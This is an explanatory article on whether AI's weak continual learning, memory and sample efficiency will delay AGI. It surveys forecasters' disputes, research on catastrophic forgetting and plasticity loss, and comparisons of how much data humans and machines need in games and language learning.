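# Continual learning, memory and sample efficiency: how much they delay AGI

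## What current models can and cannot learn after training

Continual learning is the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. People do it throughout their working lives. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, do nearly all their learning before release, and afterwards they carry little from one conversation to the next. They also need far more text and practice than people do to acquire their skills. Some researchers and forecasters expect engineers to remove or work around these limits within a few years, while others think the limits will hold back the automation of office work into the 2030s or beyond.

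Much of the dispute concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Few people agree on what the term means, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out, but a common working definition is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the theory of human intelligence testing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. By this definition, a system without lasting memory is not AGI, whatever else it can do. The paper says its score does not directly predict broad automation, meaning AI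 doing most paid intellectual work across the economy. A forecaster can therefore accept the zero for memory and still expect AI to take over most office jobs soon.

### From pretraining to use

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them step by step until the network produces useful output, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

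In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection, and each error shifts the weights slightly. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Fable 5 on public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Some of this later training uses people's ratings of the model's answers. Some uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives the model tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report finds that improvements come increasingly from these later stages.

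Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works best where a developer can simulate the task accurately. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write from experience at the coding company Cursor that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Tests can show whether a program works, but it is much harder to score in advance how happy a particular manager will be with a report.

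A model's weights normally stop changing at release. People then use the model in separate sessions, and in each one it works from its context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account at one time. A window of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) holds about 300 pages, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, and several companies now offer windows of a million tokens or more. Models can get better at a task from material in the window without any change to their weights. OpenAI demonstrated this in-context learning with GPT-3 in 2020. When the session ends, the window empties and none of its contents are stored in the weights.

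Developers leave a model's weights unchanged partly because new training tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Transformer* adds that hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself in response to every remark.

### Six months of corrections

Suppose a company hires an analyst and subscribes to an AI model in the same week, and both draft the same weekly finance report. Every Friday for six months, or 26 reports, a manager gives both the same corrections.

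In the first week, the manager asks for refunds on a separate line because the board keeps asking about them. Both drafts improve immediately. The analyst now remembers the correction, while the model has it in its context window, where it can affect the rest of that session. The next week, the analyst separates the refunds without a reminder. The model starts with an empty context window and, unless something else intervenes, combines them with sales again. Hendrycks and colleagues include a test question much like this, which asks an AI to format a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed with it earlier in the week.

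Current products use written notes to carry corrections from one session to the next. The software around a model, known as the harness, gives it tools, stored notes and a working loop. The harness can save a correction as text and put it back into the context window next time. Claude Code, a coding agent, keeps notes on a user's corrections in plain text files. Anthropic's documentation says that each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to these notes, whichever limit comes first, and that the model opens the longer files when it needs them. It also warns that the model may not strictly follow written instructions, especially vague or conflicting ones. The model is therefore likely to follow a specific note, such as "Put refunds on their own line", more reliably than a vague one, such as "write for a nervous board".

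ChatGPT's notes have improved quickly. The 2024 version saved little unless the user gave a strong cue, and its notes went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a traveller who might still get Singapore restaurant recommendations after returning from Singapore. Since 2025, a background process has written the notes from past chats. OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, put factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier. Adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the preference test unmet.

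By the twenty-sixth report, the analyst has absorbed the manager's corrections and a good deal that nobody told her, such as which figures the finance director distrusts. She can also handle a case that no correction covered. The model has perhaps a page or two of notes. Its weights have not changed since the first day unless the vendor has swapped in a newer model, and that model probably hasn't learned from this manager's corrections either, since OpenAI does not by default train on content from business customers. But the model started with far more general knowledge of accounting than the analyst, and the company can copy its notes to a hundred other sessions in moments. If the analyst resigns, the company loses most of what she has learned.

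A formula from the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on sequences of professional tasks, makes the bookkeeping exact:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness stores outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that uses e to update θ and s. The subscript n counts the updates. In the company's case, e is Friday's correction, s grows by about a line each week, and θ never changes. Continual learning can occur through changes to θ or s, though writers differ on whether both count. Transformer uses "learning" only for changes to the weights. The CLE Team also counts changes to stored notes and skills, as long as they improve later work.

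### Three deficits

The model falls short of the analyst in three ways. It does not learn on the job, so its reports do not keep getting better with practice. It has little long-term memory, which is the information from past sessions that remains available in later ones. It also has low sample efficiency, which means it must be trained on a great deal of data or practice to reach a given level of skill, while the analyst often needs only a single remark. A system can have any one of these abilities without the other two, though people tend to conflate them.

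Models can be sample-efficient within a session even without stored notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes models picking up a new notation or writing style from a handful of examples, often about as efficiently as people do. They lose the skill when the context window is cleared, so they have no memory of it and no lasting improvement.

A system can also remember without getting better at its work. If a harness kept every Friday meeting word for word, the system could say exactly what the manager said about refunds in March, but its next draft might be no better than its first. The CLE Team criticise existing memory tests for grading answers about past conversations without checking whether the retained information improves later work. OpenAI's recall figure is limited as evidence in the same way.

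Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns on the job, which makes it an exception to the rule that weights stay fixed after deployment. In March 2026 Cursor (Jackson et al.) described how it keeps retraining Composer on users' reactions. Each round collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the weights. After checks for regressions, a new version can go out about five hours after the round began. But the process pools everyone's reactions into one noisy signal and needs large batches to make progress. It doesn't give the model a memory of any user's session or use data efficiently, so one manager's 26 corrections would have almost no effect.

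### The argument for long timelines

The case that these deficits will delay automation comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Most jobs require learning on the job.
2. Present AI systems cannot do it.
3. No workaround, such as stored notes, longer context windows or more training before release, will serve instead.
4. A fix is years away.
5. Therefore broad automation is years away.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and if the first three are true, the fourth determines the date. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, accepts all four. In June 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

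Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, disputes that premise 1 is strong enough to support the argument. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but argued that other weaknesses were holding AI back on most useful tasks. Software agents in mid-2025 could not match a human given three hours, he said, usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. If he is right, ordinary improvements in competence could automate much work before anyone solves the problem of learning on the job.

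Whether premise 2 is true depends largely on what counts as learning. Anyone who counts stored notes can say that current systems already learn on the job, though badly. In the CLE Team's tests, agents could keep notes and skills but their weights were frozen, and the best system passed 47.7% of the assignments. Agents may have failed assignments because they lacked skill or because they didn't learn, so the pass rate alone doesn't settle whether the premise is true.

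Premise 3 draws the most direct opposition. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, with no special algorithm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, goes further and says models would still have a transformational impact if they stayed at roughly their current level and never gained continual learning. Greenblatt also expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency, by using large amounts of computing power, many practice environments, and lessons learned once and then deployed in every copy. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard long context windows and document search as workarounds that hide the missing ability. They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. That objection applies more to a context window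 filled with raw history than to a short, well-kept file of notes, though the analyst's job may need more than either.

Several people at the leading companies reject premise 4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, thinks a solution is much further off. He says a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was facing, without overwriting what it already knew. Nobody has demonstrated that. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. Patel himself, in a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, expected companies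 to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought the human-level version would take another five to ten. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* provides a useful scale for such claims, from routine engineering, through a breakthrough the size of the first reasoning models, to one the size of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. Continual learning is very likely years away if it needs a breakthrough of that last size, but that timeline is doubtful if routine engineering is enough.

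Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in reply to Patel's June essay that their only serious disagreement was over learning on the job. Both expected an AI to be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish around 2028. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, because he expected AI systems that outperform human programmers to speed up research itself, so that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within months. Whether AI can accelerate research that much is therefore a crux between them, which is forecasters' term for a question whose answer would change someone's forecast.

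Greenblatt, like Patel, expected dramatic change around 2032, but he thought AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best human sample efficiency. Evidence that models still lag behind people would barely change his forecast. He would move it much earlier if a model reached human sample efficiency with a similar amount of compute, because he thinks vastly superhuman systems would follow almost at once.

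## 1989 to 2024: Why neural networks forget

Since 1989, researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites a network's old abilities. Whether a fix for continual learning is years away depends partly on this problem. Researchers have several remedies, but all have drawbacks. They have also found a separate problem, which is that a network trained for long enough gradually loses its ability to learn new things.

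### How new training damages old answers

A neural network stores what it has learned in one set of weights, and most weights contribute to many answers. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, traced both the main strength and the main weakness of such networks to this sharing. Shared weights let a network handle new cases, because what it learned from one case carries over to similar ones. But changing those weights to improve one answer can make others worse.

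Training usually uses gradient descent. The network produces an output, a loss function measures how wrong it is, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error. If the training examples all come from a new task, the loss measures errors on that task only, so the weight updates take no account of the old one.

A network with two weights is enough to show forgetting. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. The loss is half the squared error, and each training step adds 0.5 × (target − output) × input to each weight. Task A has input (1, 1) and target 2, and Task B has input (1, 0) and target 3.

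Both weights start at 0. One step on task A raises each of them to 1, which makes the output 2, the right answer. Training then switches to task B, where the output is 1 and should be 3. The next step raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂'s input is 0. After more steps, w₁ settles at 3 and the network gets task B right. But task A also uses w₁, so its output has risen from 2 to 4.

The network had enough capacity for both tasks. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, it would output 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on task B alone never reaches those weights, because w₂ has no effect on task B's error.

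Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe forgetting could be. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. By French's account, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Accuracy fell at first even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets. McCloskey and Cohen varied the size of the network, the learning rate and which weights could change, but none of this reduced the forgetting enough.

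People forget much more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that conflicted with it. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot almost all of the first list after an amount of new training that left people remembering about half.

A score of zero on old material can overstate how much a network has forgotten. Other researchers measured how long networks took to relearn the material. The networks often relearned it very quickly, so some trace of it must have survived in the weights. Later work found cases where networks had lost more.

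### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Suppose the two-weight network takes a step on task A after each step on task B. The second weight now moves as well, and after ten rounds the network gets task A exactly right and is within about 0.11 of the target on task B.

The drawback of replay is that the developer must keep the old examples and train on them again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of memories grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A 1995 technique avoids the store by feeding random inputs to the trained network, recording its outputs and mixing those pairs into the new training data. It works, though less well than replaying real examples. A developer can instead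 discard the old network and train a new one on all the old and new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, described this as the most common way to add substantial new data, and noted that for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars each time. A company can afford to do this for an occasional new release, but could hardly afford to do it for every customer's corrections.

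Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which needs no old examples once it has measured which weights matter to the old task. It then makes those weights harder to move, by training on this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᴬᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, B. The sum adds a penalty for every weight θᵢ that moves away from θᴬᵢ, its value at the end of task A. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls harder the further the weight has moved, and Fᵢ sets the spring's stiffness. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's outputs on task A respond to a small change in that weight. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

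In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to task A, so both springs have a stiffness of 1. With λ = 1, training stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and both tasks are wrong by 1. The method misses the perfect solution because it protects each weight separately, even though raising w₁ does no harm to task A if w₂ falls by the same amount. If the network has a third, spare weight that affects task B but not task A, that weight's spring has no stiffness, so the weight can rise to 2 and the network gets both tasks right. Large networks have many spare weights, which is why the DeepMind team expected a good solution for a new task to lie close to the old one.

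They tested it on image recognition, where each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently, and on sequences of ten Atari games. Each game counted as 1 if the agent played at human level or above, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the agent kept losing one game as it learned another. With the penalty it learned several games, but still scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. The agent also had short-term replay and a few weights reserved for each game, so the penalty was not its only protection against forgetting. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks. The method also has to store two extra numbers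 for every weight, its old value and its importance.

A developer can instead freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. In the example, the developer would fix w₁ and w₂ and train only the third weight. Old answers then stay the same as long as the new weights aren't used for the old tasks. But the network grows with every task, the frozen parts cannot improve, and the system has to identify which task it is doing. Identifying the task may add little difficulty when tasks look very different. DeepMind's agent learned to recognise which Atari game it was playing, and telling it which game it was improved its score only a little. Two reports for the same finance director would be harder to tell apart.

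### Two memories in the brain

The theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995, explains how people might avoid the problem. On their account, the neocortex learns slowly from many experiences, which lets it discover the structure they share. The hippocampus stores a new event quickly without disturbing what the neocortex already holds, then replays the event so that the neocortex can absorb it gradually.

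French and another group independently built pairs of networks on this plan, one for new material and one for long-term storage, and both systems forgot gradually. French also described a possible case of catastrophic forgetting in animals. Rats learned that food came after 40 seconds, then that it came after 8. When the interval went back to 40 seconds, they learned it no faster than they had the first time, as if they had completely forgotten it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

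Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew on different biology. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months. If experimenters erase these connections, the mouse loses the skill. Both mechanisms could operate in the same brain. A current model with stored notes has something like the fast store and the slow one, but it usually lacks the teaching step between them. Methods such as self-distillation try to supply that step.

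### Losing the ability to learn

Any learner has to balance stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, against plasticity, the ability to take in new things. Elastic weight consolidation increases stability but gives up some plasticity. Even without it, networks can lose plasticity when they are trained for a long time.

Dohare and colleagues, a University of Alberta team that included the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning. Early on, it classified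 up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, networks with ordinary training did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, at every learning rate shown.

In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting them could not explain a drop in accuracy. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but it lost this advantage after 40 categories, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. The team also used a common reinforcement learning method to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The robot's performance collapsed after about 3 million steps even though the floor never changed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

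Inside these networks, many units had become dormant, meaning that they were almost never active, and others had become near copies of one another. Continual backpropagation, the team's remedy, keeps a running usefulness score u for each unit:

uᵢ ← 0.99 uᵢ + 0.01 |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

Here hᵢ is the unit's current output and the wᵢₖ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. Every so often the algorithm resets the lowest-scoring unit in a layer. The unit gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so that at first it has no effect on the network's answers. It is then exempt from another reset for a set number of updates, because its score also starts at zero. In the test with 100 categories, the algorithm reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

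That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity on both image problems. The robot also needed a mild penalty on large weights, and this penalty often helped even on its own. Several popular training techniques worsened the loss, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. Continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting, and the test with 100 categories could not have shown otherwise because the network was still being trained on old examples.

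### From small networks to large language models

It was unclear how much of this would carry over to large language models. McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny and started from random weights, and the scrambled-digit tasks shared almost no visual structure. A language model has already been trained on a vast range of text, including thousands of documents that resemble a new kind of report. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared in networks that had first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain. Dohare and colleagues could not run their tests on large language models because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars.

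Two later studies looked for lost plasticity in language models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining could make a model do worse after fine-tuning. The effect appeared in one-billion-parameter models pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of text per turn. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which it had not been trained on before, and measured how quickly it learned.

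All the models eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones did so later. The researchers fitted the onset of this decline to T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269, where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token turns. The decline would then begin at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion, so doubling a model's size less than doubles the delay. The seven-billion figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained was less than a twentieth of that size. The measured effect was also small. The largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it began to decline.

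These amounts of text are far larger than anything a model would see at work. A manager's 26 corrections come to perhaps a few thousand words. If lost plasticity hampers learning on the job, most of the damage will probably have happened before release. That is possible, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity decline in small models trained on all eight languages mixed together.

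Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 published models with the earlier versions they were trained from, using 12 sets of test questions. They counted the questions that a model got right before the extra training and wrong after it, because an average score can hide losses behind gains elsewhere. They also corrected for luck, since two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show 25% "forgetting". Most of the losses were low to moderate, far below what the continual learning literature had led them to expect, and larger models tended to lose less. Losses were greater in cultural knowledge than in most other areas.

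Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in the form of the model's output. A model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Like the quick relearning in the early experiments, this suggests that a model can give a wrong answer after training without having lost the knowledge.

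### Does reinforcement learning cause less forgetting?

The kind of training also seems to matter. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else has supplied, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own successful attempts. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured its accuracy on that task and on others. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

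| Training task | Fine-tuning: gain on task | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with smaller losses from fine-tuning.

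Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar gap. They proposed that when a question has many correct answers, reinforcement learning favours those the model was already fairly likely to give, while fine-tuning can pull it towards someone else's very different ones. They measured how far the model's outputs shifted on the new task using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This shift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor, accounting for only 58% in the small network even when weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation. When the researchers fine-tuned that network on correct answers chosen to be as close as possible to its existing ones, it forgot even less than with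 reinforcement learning.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports part of this account by proving, in a very simple model, that correct examples can cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style. Chen and colleagues agree that training on the model's own answers is what protects old abilities, but found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their tests. They also showed that fine-tuning can get most of the benefit, with less compute than full reinforcement learning, if the model writes new answers before each pass through the training data.

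Researchers dispute the size of the gap. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from the two methods in published reasoning models, perhaps because developers had already chosen their data and settings with care. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) argues that fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think. It notes that some earlier studies used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate only by results on the new task, and it cites evidence that a lower rate can preserve old abilities with little loss of performance on the new task. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate. Their model forgot less but never caught up on the new task, even with more training. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities in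 a 3-billion-parameter model but took longer to teach it the new task.

Forgetting in large language models therefore looks manageable in a single, well-chosen round of training, though *CapTrack* (2026) warns that most studies test only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice. Six months of weekly corrections would mean 26 rounds of training, each with one correction to learn from and no automatic score for the next draft. The comparisons of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning did not test anything like these conditions.

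## 2015 to 2026: Measuring how much data people and machines need

Researchers have compared how much data machines and people need mainly in video games and language, where they can count how much practice each gets. Early systems needed at least hundreds of times as much practice as a person. Some later systems need far less, usually because they do more computation on each piece of real data.

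### Practice at games

In 2015, DeepMind published DQN, a system that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play. The human players it was compared with had about two hours to practice each game.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed much more. In the first version's 14-day training run, each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by bit-tech. Vinyals and Silver, two of its developers, said in an online Q&A that this was about 10 million games, the most any agent had played. A professional who played eight hours a day for ten years would get a little over three years of play.

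A later version reached the game's top league. Learning to imitate recorded human games placed it above 84% of ranked players, and another 44 days of training against a pool of other AI players placed it above 99.8%, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The training speeds they report imply a total of roughly 13,000 years of play across the pool's 12 learning agents, which isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 200 years for a single agent.

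EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, cut the practice to the same two hours that people had. Its scores use a standard scale:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play scores 0% and the human players score 100%. Over 26 games, EfficientZero's mean score was 194.3% and its median was 109.0%. DQN, trained on 500 times as much data, had a mean of 220% and a median of 96%.

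EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. Its score of about 1,430% in Breakout raised its mean a lot. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it got 97 points, compared with 69,571 for the human players. EfficientZero V2, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%, but still got only about 100 points in Private Eye.

EfficientZero learns more from each frame by building a model of the game. One part turns the screen into a numerical summary, and another predicts the next summary from the current one and a button press. Before each move, the system uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of moves. The most important change from its predecessor, MuZero, was to train each predicted summary to match the summary of the screen that came next. The game's score is a single number that often doesn't change, whereas the next screen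 provides hundreds of numbers to learn from. Without this change, the median score fell from 109% to 34%.

### Three ways to count two hours

The two hours cover only real play, which amounts to 100,000 steps. EfficientZero stores those steps and returns to them repeatedly. It draws 256 stored positions at a time and does this 120,000 times, and it plans again from nearly every position it draws. Each plan involves 50 imagined steps. These settings give very different totals:

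| What is counted | Total | For each real step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real play | 100,000 | 1 |
| Stored positions drawn for training | about 31 million | about 300 |
| Steps imagined while playing | 5 million | 50 |
| Steps imagined while planning again | about 1.5 billion | about 15,000 |

The last row assumes one search for each position drawn. At the game's normal speed, 1.5 billion steps would take more than three years. A participant in the forum discussion *Misc questions about EfficientZero* put the computing time for one run at seven hours on four graphics processors.

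"Sample efficiency" can refer to any of these counts. Real steps matter most when experience is slow or expensive to collect, as it is for a robot or for an assistant learning from a manager. Imagined steps and repeated passes add to the computing cost. AlphaStar's 200 years of play all count as real steps, because its agents played the actual game. But since the game is software, DeepMind could run many copies of it at once, which a company can't do with its finance department.

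Similarly, the two hours of human practice leave out the learning people do when they imagine moves and rehearse what happened. They also leave out the replay of experiences that, according to the theory of complementary learning systems, takes place in the hippocampus.

### What people already know

People also start a new game with years of knowledge about the world. To measure how much this helps, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, and takes a key to a door (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018). They then changed how things looked, and in one version how the ladders worked, while keeping the layout and the goal the same. They recruited 120 people for each version and gave them no instructions beyond the controls.

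| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing background, and platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
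| All these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

Players did worse when the researchers hid which things were objects than when they hid what the objects were. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all visual cues masked, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. These players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left.

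The researchers compared people with a machine only on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning agent that sought out novelty needed about 4 million either way. Removing familiar cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The fully masked game was too large for the agent to solve, so the researchers couldn't measure how much of the advantage would remain there.

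### A child's supply of words

Recordings of young children suggest that they hear adults say a few million words a year. At that rate, a 12-year-old has heard tens of millions of words, which researchers often round up to 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. Both are more than 100,000 times as much language as the child has heard. Some writers put the gap as high as a million-fold. These figures leave out everything else a child sees, hears and touches.

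The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the number of words a child encounters. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the aims as cheaper training and a better understanding of how people learn language.

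Repeated passes caused trouble here too. In 2024, models that went through the text more times did better, which favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers also thought it implausible that a child would hear the same passage dozens or hundreds of times. For 2025 they capped total exposure at 1 billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, which allows ten passes through a full-sized collection. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give these average scores on language tests:

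| Word budget | GPT-2 with ordinary training | Best version of the 2024 winner | 2025 winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 55.4 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| 10 million | 49.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. No 2025 entry beat it with the larger budget. The 2025 winner with the smaller budget also fills in hidden words, and its training concentrates on the words it predicts least well. Trained on 10 million words, it outscored ordinary GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so on this measure the better method cut data needs by more than a factor of ten. The comparison may overstate the gain, because the organisers intended GPT-2 only as a naive baseline.

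Some of these models match a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. Wilcox (2025), reviewing the first challenge, concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in the way people plausibly do. The models are much weaker at understanding. The 2025 models fell short of people on tasks such as answering questions about a passage, and they scored little better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. Another paper at the 2025 workshop tested whether models could detect when a speaker broke the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer, and found that models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

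BabyLM models also fail to learn reliably from examples in the context window. The organisers had hoped to test them by prompting but had to fine-tune them on up to 10,000 examples per task. Earlier research found that the internal circuits behind in-context learning appear only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training, more than any BabyLM entrant may use, even counting repeats. The 2026 challenge keeps the same word budgets and adds Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

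### Using more computation in place of data

Developers of large models have usually found it cheaper to add new text than to get more out of old text. As new text becomes scarcer for them, researchers are testing what extra computation can do instead. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) tests this on BabyLM because the benchmark's standard tracks limit the number of words but not the computation spent on each one.

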